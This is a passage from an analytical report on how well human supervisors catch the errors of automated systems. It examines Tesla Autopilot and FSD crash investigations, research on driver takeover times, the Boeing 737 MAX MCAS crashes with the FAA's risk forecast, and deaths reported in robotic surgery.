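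The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate, because measuring that requires knowing how many miles people drove on Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update. NHTSA's file lists no injuries in the 20 crashes, but the agency opened the inquiry about four months after the recall, when deaths would have been unlikely whether or not the recall worked.

### Full Self-Driving at red lights and in poor visibility

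In most of the fatal Autopilot crashes, the car did not respond to a hazard that was already on the road. FSD can also create a hazard where none existed, and the supervising driver's time to react then starts only when the car begins to make the error.

NHTSA opened an investigation of this kind of error in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six crashes a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a common fault. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

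Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines. According to NHTSA, some did this with little notice to the driver or opportunity to intervene. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning.

A driver can stop a car that sets off at a red light, but has only a few seconds to do so. Accelerating at a moderate two metres per second squared, the car travels ten metres in about three seconds. A driver watching the light will probably brake, but one who looked down at his phone after seeing the car stop correctly may not look up until he is in the path of other traffic.

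NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, asks the company to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash and to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by the date of the letter. Ott reports that NHTSA later extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026. If the answers are complete, they could show how many of FSD's errors a perfect supervisor would have caught, which would put an upper limit on the catch rate for these crashes.

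A separate investigation concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect when they can't see well and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the government the following June, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

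These crashes are a hard test of Lee's idea that people and machines make different mistakes. Glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras, so the supervisor may be least able to help when help is most needed. But a driver can notice fog and slow down, whereas FSD apparently kept driving as it would in clear conditions.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that it covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) says the analysis will assess whether FSD alerts drivers with enough time to respond. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. The agency also demands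 Tesla's records about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone.

NHTSA has been less concerned about Tesla's cars braking when nothing is in the way, which has proved far less dangerous than failing to brake. Owners complained of sudden deceleration at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead, but NHTSA closed that investigation, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Uber had delayed emergency braking in its test car because it was concerned about this kind of false alarm.

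### Fatal crashes reported in 2026

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, and says the public had never connected those four to Autopilot or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in partly redacted federal records. July's record count doesn't show that the software is getting worse, because miles driven with it may have grown faster than crashes.

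The presence of Autopilot or FSD in a crash report also doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Texas and killed a woman inside her home. Local authorities first said that its driving assistance was engaged. The NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down and that the car was going faster than 70 mph, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The driver said that he had switched on FSD and then passed out. If the finding holds, the death came from a human overriding the machine and would count towards h, although the driver wasn't supervising the car if he was unconscious.

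A crash in California that October looks more like the ones that started the first investigation. A Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* says the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact. If it was, the car failed to respond to a marked closure, and its checks on the driver failed to stop him sleeping.

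### Tesla's comparison of miles between crashes

Tesla argues that its systems make driving safer overall. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles in Teslas using Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, against an American average that it put at one per 700,000 miles, approximately. By these figures, a Tesla on Autopilot goes about ten times as far between crashes as the average car.

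Much of the difference comes from what Tesla counts as a crash. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data mainly on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, and its published rates usually count only those crashes. But only 18% of the crashes that American police record set off an airbag. If the national average counts all police-reported crashes, the average car goes about 3.9 million miles between airbag crashes, and Tesla's tenfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. Even severe crashes can be missing from Tesla's data, because a damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can prevent the car from reporting them.

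Road type could account for the rest. Suppose a driver has one crash per five million miles on highways and one per million on city streets, whether or not Autopilot is on. He uses Autopilot only on highways, and does 80% of his other driving in the city. He will average one crash per five million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.2 million without it. Autopilot will appear to make him about four times safer, even though it has no effect on his crash rate on either kind of road. Waymo's benchmark avoids much of this distortion by comparing Waymo's cars with people driving on similar streets.

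The drivers and cars differ too. The average American car is about 12 years old, while most Teslas are much newer and have automatic emergency braking that works whether or not Autopilot is on. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of the difference in equipment. But drivers tend to take over from Autopilot when the weather or traffic gets worse, so the harder miles count as manual driving. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. With those figures and a record of road types and conditions, NHTSA could make a much better comparison than the one Tesla publishes.

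In 2024 two insurers' organisations, the IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies comparing Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and similar features already do. David Harkey, the IIHS president, compared it to power windows, a convenience with no proven safety benefit.

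These studies avoid Tesla's problem with the definition of a crash, but insurers usually know only whether a car has partial automation, not whether the driver had switched it on. If owners use it for a small part of their driving, even a large benefit or harm would be hard to detect in insurance claims. The studies also cover simpler systems than today's FSD. Their results give no reason to think that supervised cars are causing a large net increase in deaths or that they are many times safer.

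### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

Tesla's warnings are meant to keep drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. A test-track experiment suggests that this isn't always enough. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or garbage bag. The automation did not avoid it, so the driver had to steer or brake.

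Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true proportion could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation. The drivers had watched the car behave correctly for half an hour and did not realize in time that they needed to act. They therefore failed at the second step of the catch rate, choosing the right response, after passing the first. A gaze-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive until impact.

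The 28% shouldn't be applied directly to Teslas on public roads. Each driver faced only one surprise, on a test track, where people may assume they will be kept safe. Many drivers would also reasonably be willing to hit a garbage bag. On the other hand, the drivers had only half an hour to come to trust the machine, while some Tesla owners have been using theirs for years. The result makes it doubtful that enforcing attention more strictly could raise the catch rate close to 100%.

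### How little time a handover can leave

Even a driver who understands that he must act needs time to do it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. The average was a little under three seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the experiment and when they received a warning they could hear or feel. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

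At 70 mph, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to start braking must begin responding about 4.7 seconds before he would reach a stationary object to avoid hitting it. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. An average response to a sudden handover would have been too slow to avoid many of those 50 crashes, although a driver who had been watching the road could have reacted sooner. Most drivers in NHTSA's sample also had no useful warning, unlike many participants in the experiments.

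Even a driver who responds quickly may not be able to prevent a crash. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone company, was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on when it approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car detected an obstacle, alerted the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and steered and braked. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the alert, and three university students died.

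One second is very fast compared with the times in the takeover experiments. Normal braking from that speed would have required about the distance the car covered in two seconds at its original speed, plus the distance it travelled while the driver reacted, so even a perfect response to the alert might only have reduced the force of the impact. A driver who was already watching the road could have seen the roadworks before the car detected them, and the same system had earlier warned this driver about inattention. But if a company relies on an alert to bring back the driver's attention, the alert has to come much earlier than this one did.

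China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responded within weeks. At a meeting in April 2025, it told carmakers not to exaggerate their systems in advertising or use terms such as "autonomous driving" for partial automation. It also restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers. That September it published a draft compulsory safety standard for partial automation, which would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

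### What cameras can do about inattention

Monitoring drivers with a camera seems to work better than measuring force on the steering wheel. In 2022 the American Automobile Association tested four cars on a California highway with drivers who pretended to be distracted. The cars with cameras alerted drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than the cars that relied on the steering wheel. A car at highway speed travels nearly a mile in that time, so the cameras would have warned some drivers before a hazard was in view.

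The test measured how soon a warning came, not whether it prevented crashes. Drivers could still evade both kinds of system for a time. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems, including Autopilot and FSD, and found 11 poor and none good. Better monitoring should reduce how many drivers sleep or watch films. It can do much less for the drivers in Victor's experiment, or for someone who has two seconds to avoid a wall.

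A car that requires full attention is also less attractive to buyers, who want these systems partly so that they can concentrate less on driving. This may help explain why Tesla made part of its recall optional and reversible.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without a safety monitor

Tesla is now moving from supervised cars to driverless ones. It started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service there with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees the car making a mistake can't take the wheel. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that Cybercabs meet federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla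 Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

The change could allow a comparison that the rest of Tesla's record lacks, between similar software on similar streets with and without a person watching. That would require crash counts and mileage for each arrangement, and companies don't have to disclose their mileage. A petition that NHTSA received in September 2026 alleges that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists four incidents and no crashes. These figures don't show how the monitors affected safety.

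Even with the mileage, the comparison would take a long time. If Tesla's cars had injury crashes at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, and removing the monitor doubled that rate, the cars with monitors and the cars without would each need to drive about 35 million miles for a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect would require far more. Tesla also has good reason to remove the monitors first where the software performs best, and to keep improving the software as it does so. The cars without monitors could then crash less often than the cars with them, even if the monitors had been preventing crashes.

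## The Boeing 737 MAX and the FAA's forecast of further crashes

Airline pilots train for years and rehearse emergencies in simulators, so they should supervise a machine much better than the average Tesla owner. Boeing relied on them to step in if the 737 MAX's flight-control software pushed the nose down by mistake. The software did this on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. It did the same on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

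Between the two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, estimated how many more crashes there would be if Boeing didn't fix the software. Unlike Lee's toll, this forecast comes with a calculation, which includes an explicit rate at which the human supervisors catch errors.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The software is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added it because of the size and position of the MAX's engines, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. Near a stall, the new engines made the nose more likely to rise. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

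Boeing described how MCAS worked in slides for its own safety board, and the slides were later published in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement took about nine seconds.

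A pilot could interrupt MCAS by pressing a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back, but the switch also reset the software. Five seconds after the pilot released it, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If the pilot reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees that MCAS moved the stabiliser each time, the stabiliser would end up one degree further out of place after every round, until the pilot could not raise the nose even by pulling the control column all the way back. Pulling the column normally stopped the stabiliser from moving the wrong way, but Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass that safeguard. To keep MCAS from restarting, the pilots had to flip cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

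MCAS was fixed code, not trained on data, but it counts as an autonomous machine because it acted without a command. The pilots were on the loop, and MCAS made decision errors when it activated on false sensor data. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the final report on the Lion Air accident found that a replacement sensor had a calibration error of 21 degrees. The document argues that investigators overlooked other plausible scenarios. The second sensor and the view from the window could both have shown that the nose was not too high.

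### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing certified MCAS without testing the malfunction that caused the crashes. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, describes a simulator test in which MCAS moved the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Engineers did not test a failed sensor or repeated activations. The test caused no significant handling difficulties, so they rated a fault as "Major". Such a fault is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a limit that a single sensor can usually meet.

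Later flight tests showed that MCAS was too weak at low speeds, and Boeing raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. But Boeing had already finished its failure analysis and didn't repeat it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had also judged that repeated activations were no worse than a single one. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which strongly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but they took these points from Boeing's own presentation to the regulator.

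Boeing already had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of informing the FAA. In a 2016 email, an employee wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as happened on flight 610.

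Boeing relied on pilots to supervise MCAS, but most of them didn't know it existed. In March 2016 the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove it from the pilots' manual. After the first crash, a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that a fault in MCAS was not a single point of failure, because the trained pilot was also part of the system.

### What the crews faced

MCAS is known to have malfunctioned on three flights. The first was on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. Satcom Guru's *Regulations around augmentation systems* (2019), a blog post by an avionics engineer, says the crew recognised a runaway stabiliser only after another pilot observing in the cockpit suggested it. They recovered and landed safely. Human supervision caught the malfunction, but most flights don't have an extra pilot observing.

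The next day's crew had no such help. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it until the aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after takeoff. They clearly noticed that something was wrong, but they failed at the second of the catch rate's three steps, choosing the right response.

The false reading had other effects that made the problem harder to diagnose. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, could go off on only one side of the cockpit. Alerts could appear because the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides. The column could also become harder to pull, because another system increases the force needed when the angle-of-attack reading is high. Pilots are normally supposed to lower the nose in response to a stall warning, but here the danger was that the nose was already going down.

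An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have pointed to the cause, but it didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force who testified to Congress for a society of human-factors specialists, said that the signs of an MCAS fault differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. This slowed the diagnosis. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing and its test pilots described the failure as simple to detect and correct, which it probably was for someone who knew what to expect.

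On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed nine possible signs of a false sensor reading and told crews to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. It did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had named the system in a draft but removed the name because they thought an unfamiliar system might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines three days after the directive.

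The Ethiopian crew therefore had instructions that the Lion Air crews lacked. Satcom Guru suggested soon after the crash that the crew might still have missed the fault. Ethiopia's investigators later reported that the crew did use the cutout switches but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. Electric power to the stabiliser came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On that account, the pilots chose the right response but failed at the third step, acting in time, during a flight that lasted six minutes.

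### The forecast of 3 December 2018

The FAA made its forecast with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, its standard method for estimating the risk from a known fault. It estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, there would be 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,920.9 deaths over the life of an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives 30 to 40.

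The FAA assumed that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* adds that they would have to do so within ten seconds. The FAA also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The totals average about 190 deaths per crash, with 181 on board and nine on the ground.

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft that replaces the 2011 edition, calculates the fleet's risk by multiplying how often the fault occurs per unit of flying, the amount of flying, the probability that the fault leads to a crash, and the deaths per crash. The share of crews who fail is part of the third factor, so doubling that share doubles the expected deaths.

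The number of malfunctions behind the forecast follows from this. If 15.4 crashes result when one crew in 100 fails, there must be 15.4 ÷ 0.01, or 1,540, activations that would be fatal without a correct response. The forecast is then

1,540 × 0.01 × 190 ≈ 2,900 deaths

The FAA's assumption amounts to a catch rate of 0.99. The table changes the share of crews who fail and keeps the FAA's other inputs.

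| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 3 | 513 | 97,000 |
| 2 in 3 | 1,027 | 195,000 |
| All | 1,540 | 292,000 |

If no one had successfully intervened, one software fault in one model of aircraft would have killed nearly 300,000 people, which is within Lee's range. That could not have happened, because regulators would have grounded the aircraft long before the thousandth crash. They grounded it after the second, and the toll was 346. People who could stop the whole fleet provided most of the protection against the larger totals, and the pilots provided much less.

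### How the assumption compares with the record

Two of the three crews known to have faced the malfunction crashed. But 2 in 3 is a poor estimate of how often crews would fail to correct it, because there were only three flights and the Lion Air crews had not received the FAA's directive. Other crews may also have corrected the malfunction without anyone connecting it with MCAS, and these cases would leave little trace in the records, like those of Tesla owners who brake in time.

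The FAA's figures allow a rough estimate of how many such recoveries could be missing. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 1,540 activations would mean one every 94 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and flew about 113 aircraft-years. The FAA's rate implies about 1.2 activations in that period, and there was at least one, on the Ethiopian flight. There is no reason to think that dozens of crews had quietly dealt with the fault.

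The rate of activations in the forecast therefore looks reasonable, although the FAA may have based it on the Lion Air flights. The error was in the share of crews assumed to respond correctly. The chance of another crash in those four months would have been about 1% if 1% of crews failed to respond correctly, and about a third if a third failed. One crash can't determine the failure rate, but this one was about 30 times as likely at the higher rate.

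The FAA has not explained where the 1% came from. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he reached the same figure in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure, and their estimates varied hugely. He chose an average, guided by his own 35 years of experience with flight controls. He said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative". The forecast of 2,920.9 deaths, given to one decimal place, is a good example.

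Ten seconds was also a strange limit to combine with a 99% success rate, because Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than that in a simulator and was presumably better prepared than an airline crew. The FAA may not have known about his test, but it knew about the alarms, because its directive of the previous month listed them. Drivers usually need much less than ten seconds to take back control of a car, but they generally have one obvious thing to do, while the MAX crews first had to work out which of several warnings mattered.

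### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA treated its forecast of 15 crashes as a reason to fix the aircraft rather than ground it. Under FAA rules, any forecast above 0.02 crashes over the life of a fleet requires at least a directive to airlines, according to The Columbian. The FAA had already issued one. It recorded on its form that the risk to the fleet in the months until the software fix was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations", according to the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives.

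That conclusion followed from the 1% assumption. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If Boeing had kept delivering aircraft at the same pace, the fleet would have flown about 270 aircraft-years by then, with about three activations. The chance of a crash before the fix was about 3% if one crew in 100 failed, but about 60% if one in three did. Officials who believed that the pilots would almost certainly cope for eight months could let the MAX keep flying without believing that 15 crashes were acceptable.

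Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the uncorrected software, which increased the number of possible malfunctions while crews were trying to limit the harm from each one. On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two members of Congress, and the agency described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". He later told the House committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the forecast. When asked whether what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the first crash raised serious red flags for him, he said no, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

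The FAA didn't publish the forecast. The House committee released it a year later, on 11 December 2019. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety. He also called the assumption about crews tragically wrong but the analysis correct. The analysis was correct only in a loose sense. It predicted that MCAS would cause more crashes, but it implied one every two or three years in a mature fleet of thousands, and the next happened within 14 weeks in a fleet of a few hundred.

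Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told the hearing that the agency doesn't consider any number of accidents acceptable. He said the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time of the analysis, but in later written answers he said it knew after that crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The final accident report was still months away, so his claim about the root cause is defensible if he meant the full explanation. But it doesn't explain why the FAA waited, since the forecast was about the MCAS fault.

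The FAA and Boeing also offered more technical defences. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner, for its article *‘Clear from the beginning’*, that analyses of this kind often overstate the danger of a crash. That wasn't true of this fault, though it may be true of many others. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, and that the directive and the timetable for the fix were consistent with both. Two analyses that shared an assumption about pilots would agree even if the assumption was wrong. The FAA made another assessment on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, and grounded the aircraft the next day.

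By then, the MAX had had roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per ten million for the previous 737, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The previous 737 flew without MCAS, so nearly all of the 346 deaths are probably net deaths as well as gross ones. Boeing needed MCAS to meet the handling requirements for the MAX, and there is no evidence that it prevented any crashes.

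Congress then ordered an independent review of the FAA's method, and a panel of the National Academies of Sciences carried it out. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX forecast with the panel. According to The Columbian, the panel recommended that the agency measure how crews perform in a wide range of situations, show how much a forecast changes when its inputs change, and have serious incidents independently reviewed. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. A table like the one above takes a few minutes to produce, and it would have shown the FAA's managers that their decision depended almost entirely on an unmeasured number.

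### How the redesign changed the pilots' task

The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, describes changes to the software, displays and checklists. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially, so a 21-degree error in one sensor, like the one on the Lion Air flight, would no longer activate it. A pilot could in principle have made this check by comparing the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit, but the software makes it every time and before the stabiliser moves.

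Two sensors can still be wrong together, for example if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. Boeing therefore also limited what MCAS can do after it starts. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer raise the nose with the column alone. The aircraft's two flight computers now also check each other's commands to the stabiliser and can stop a wrong one. This covers faults in the computers themselves, which a second sensor would not reveal.

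The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every MAX. The FAA revised the checklists for a runaway stabiliser and for unreliable readings, and required pilots to train for these failures in a simulator. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of earlier 737s could fly it without simulator training.

These changes reduce the error rate e and also make the pilots' job easier. In the original design, a crew facing a false activation had to find the cause among several alarms, flip the right switches and correct the stabiliser before it moved too far. Now the same sensor fault should leave them with an alert, MCAS switched off and an aircraft they can fly by hand. They still have to deal with unreliable readings, and the stick shaker can still go off when there is no stall. But the crew should survive even if they take a minute to understand what has happened, or never work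 it out, provided they keep flying the aircraft.

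## Surgical robots and the deaths reported to the US regulator

Most surgical robots make no decisions. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, a surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and the robot copies the movements with small instruments inside the patient. The surgeon is in the loop in the strict sense, because no instrument should move until the surgeon moves the controls. The MAX's pilots, by contrast, could respond only after MCAS had moved the tail. Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), and surgeons control nearly all of the robots' movements.

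The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received reports of well over a hundred deaths in robotic surgery. These deaths are poor evidence for Kai-Fu Lee's claim, because in most of the operations the robot made no choice that could have killed anyone.

### How much the robots do by themselves

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models with new features, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions of Levels 4 and 5 below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

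| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
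| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions and decides which ones it should carry out. The TSolution One, a Level 3 robot for knee and hip replacements, plans how to shape the patient's bone. Once the surgeon approves the plan (in the loop), the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor (on the loop).

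Researchers disagree about how to rate such machines. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets the parameters. The rating matters less for Kai-Fu Lee's claim than whether the machine makes choices during the operation that nobody has approved. A milling robot mostly follows an approved plan, so the surgeon's best chance to catch a planning error is before the cutting starts. The ARTAS iX, another Level 3 robot, makes more of its own choices because it tracks each hair follicle and adjusts when the patient moves. But it does hair transplants, where a wrong choice is unlikely to kill anyone.

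### The 144 reported deaths

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of deaths reported with surgical robots. It uses data from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of incidents in which someone suspects a medical device was involved. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report such incidents, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily.

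The researchers searched 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers, and removed duplicates. They then used software to extract details from the written descriptions, such as the type of operation, what went wrong and how the surgical team responded, and checked the results by hand. This left 10,624 reports, about 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors.

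The people who filed the reports labelled 144 of them as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions, and gave another 1,028 a different label or none. The labels are not entirely reliable, because the researchers found 160 reports that described an injury but had another label.

American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the period, so there was one reported death for every 12,000 procedures. From 2007 on, reported deaths and injuries together stayed at around 83 per 100,000 procedures. Reported deaths alone were 5.7 per 100,000 in gynecology, urology and general surgery, but 52.2 per 100,000 in a group of mainly heart, chest, and head and neck surgery.

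The da Vinci was the only robot approved for this range of operations, so a difference between models can't explain the ninefold gap. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the operations with more deaths are more complex and that surgeons in those fields have less experience with robots.

### What the patients died of

Alemzadeh and colleagues also read the descriptions of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012 and sorted them by the cause given.

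| Cause given in the report | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Inherent risks and complications of surgery | 43 |
| None | 27 |
| Patient's history or state of health | 10 |
| Mistake by the surgeon or staff | 6 |

At least 64 of these patients died after the operation, mostly from infection, heavy bleeding or existing illness. Fifteen died during it, five of them because of accidental cuts or punctures, which can also happen when a surgeon uses ordinary instruments.

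A separate count covers all 144 deaths by type of malfunction, and only five appear in reports of a technical problem. Two of the five come under "unintended operation of instruments", the category closest to a decision error. But this category includes instruments that stopped working or that the robot failed to recognise, as well as those that moved by themselves. In a preprint of the same study (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), 37% of the reports in this category also involved broken parts such as cables and wires, and a wrong movement caused by a broken cable is a mechanical failure rather than a decision error.

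None of the 144 deaths is therefore confirmed to have been caused by a decision error, though a few could have been. A third of the 86 reports gave no cause, and the researchers did not review the causes of the 58 deaths reported in 2013. Manufacturers filed nearly all the reports, and they have an obvious reason to prefer explanations that don't involve the robot.

The database also misses many incidents. Individual hospitals have reported malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic procedures, compared with 0.46% in MAUDE. Injuries and deaths in MAUDE amount to about 0.08% of procedures, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%, 25 times as high. If deaths were underreported by the same factor, the true number over the 14 years would be about 3,600, most of them still due to the ordinary risks of surgery.

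The reports also don't allow an estimate of net deaths. The researchers warn that MAUDE can't be used to compare robotic with non-robotic surgery, because it has no control group. Some of the 144 patients would probably have died in a conventional operation, and robotic surgery may have saved others who don't appear in the database.

### When the robot moved by itself

The preprint's appendix describes three heart or chest operations in which an arm or instrument moved unexpectedly. In a 2008 report, an arm holding a device that steadies the beating heart moved without explanation and damaged the left ventricle. In a 2010 report, forceps seemed to stick, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In 2012, an arm jumped and the forceps on it tore an artery in the chest.

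The surgeons were at the controls and could not prevent any of these injuries, but they limited the harm. In two operations they switched to open surgery, and in the third the surgeon cut out the damaged section of the artery and used the healthy part for the bypass. The catch rate for these three cases would still be zero, even though the surgeons' presence may have saved the patients' lives. A car's safety driver has no comparable chance to repair the harm after a collision.

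Surgeons at a console also have less information than those at an operating table. They sit some distance from the patient and have no peripheral vision, so they can't see the robot's arms moving around the body. The system gave them no sense of touch, and some of the reported injuries happened because the surgeon could not feel how hard an instrument was pulling.

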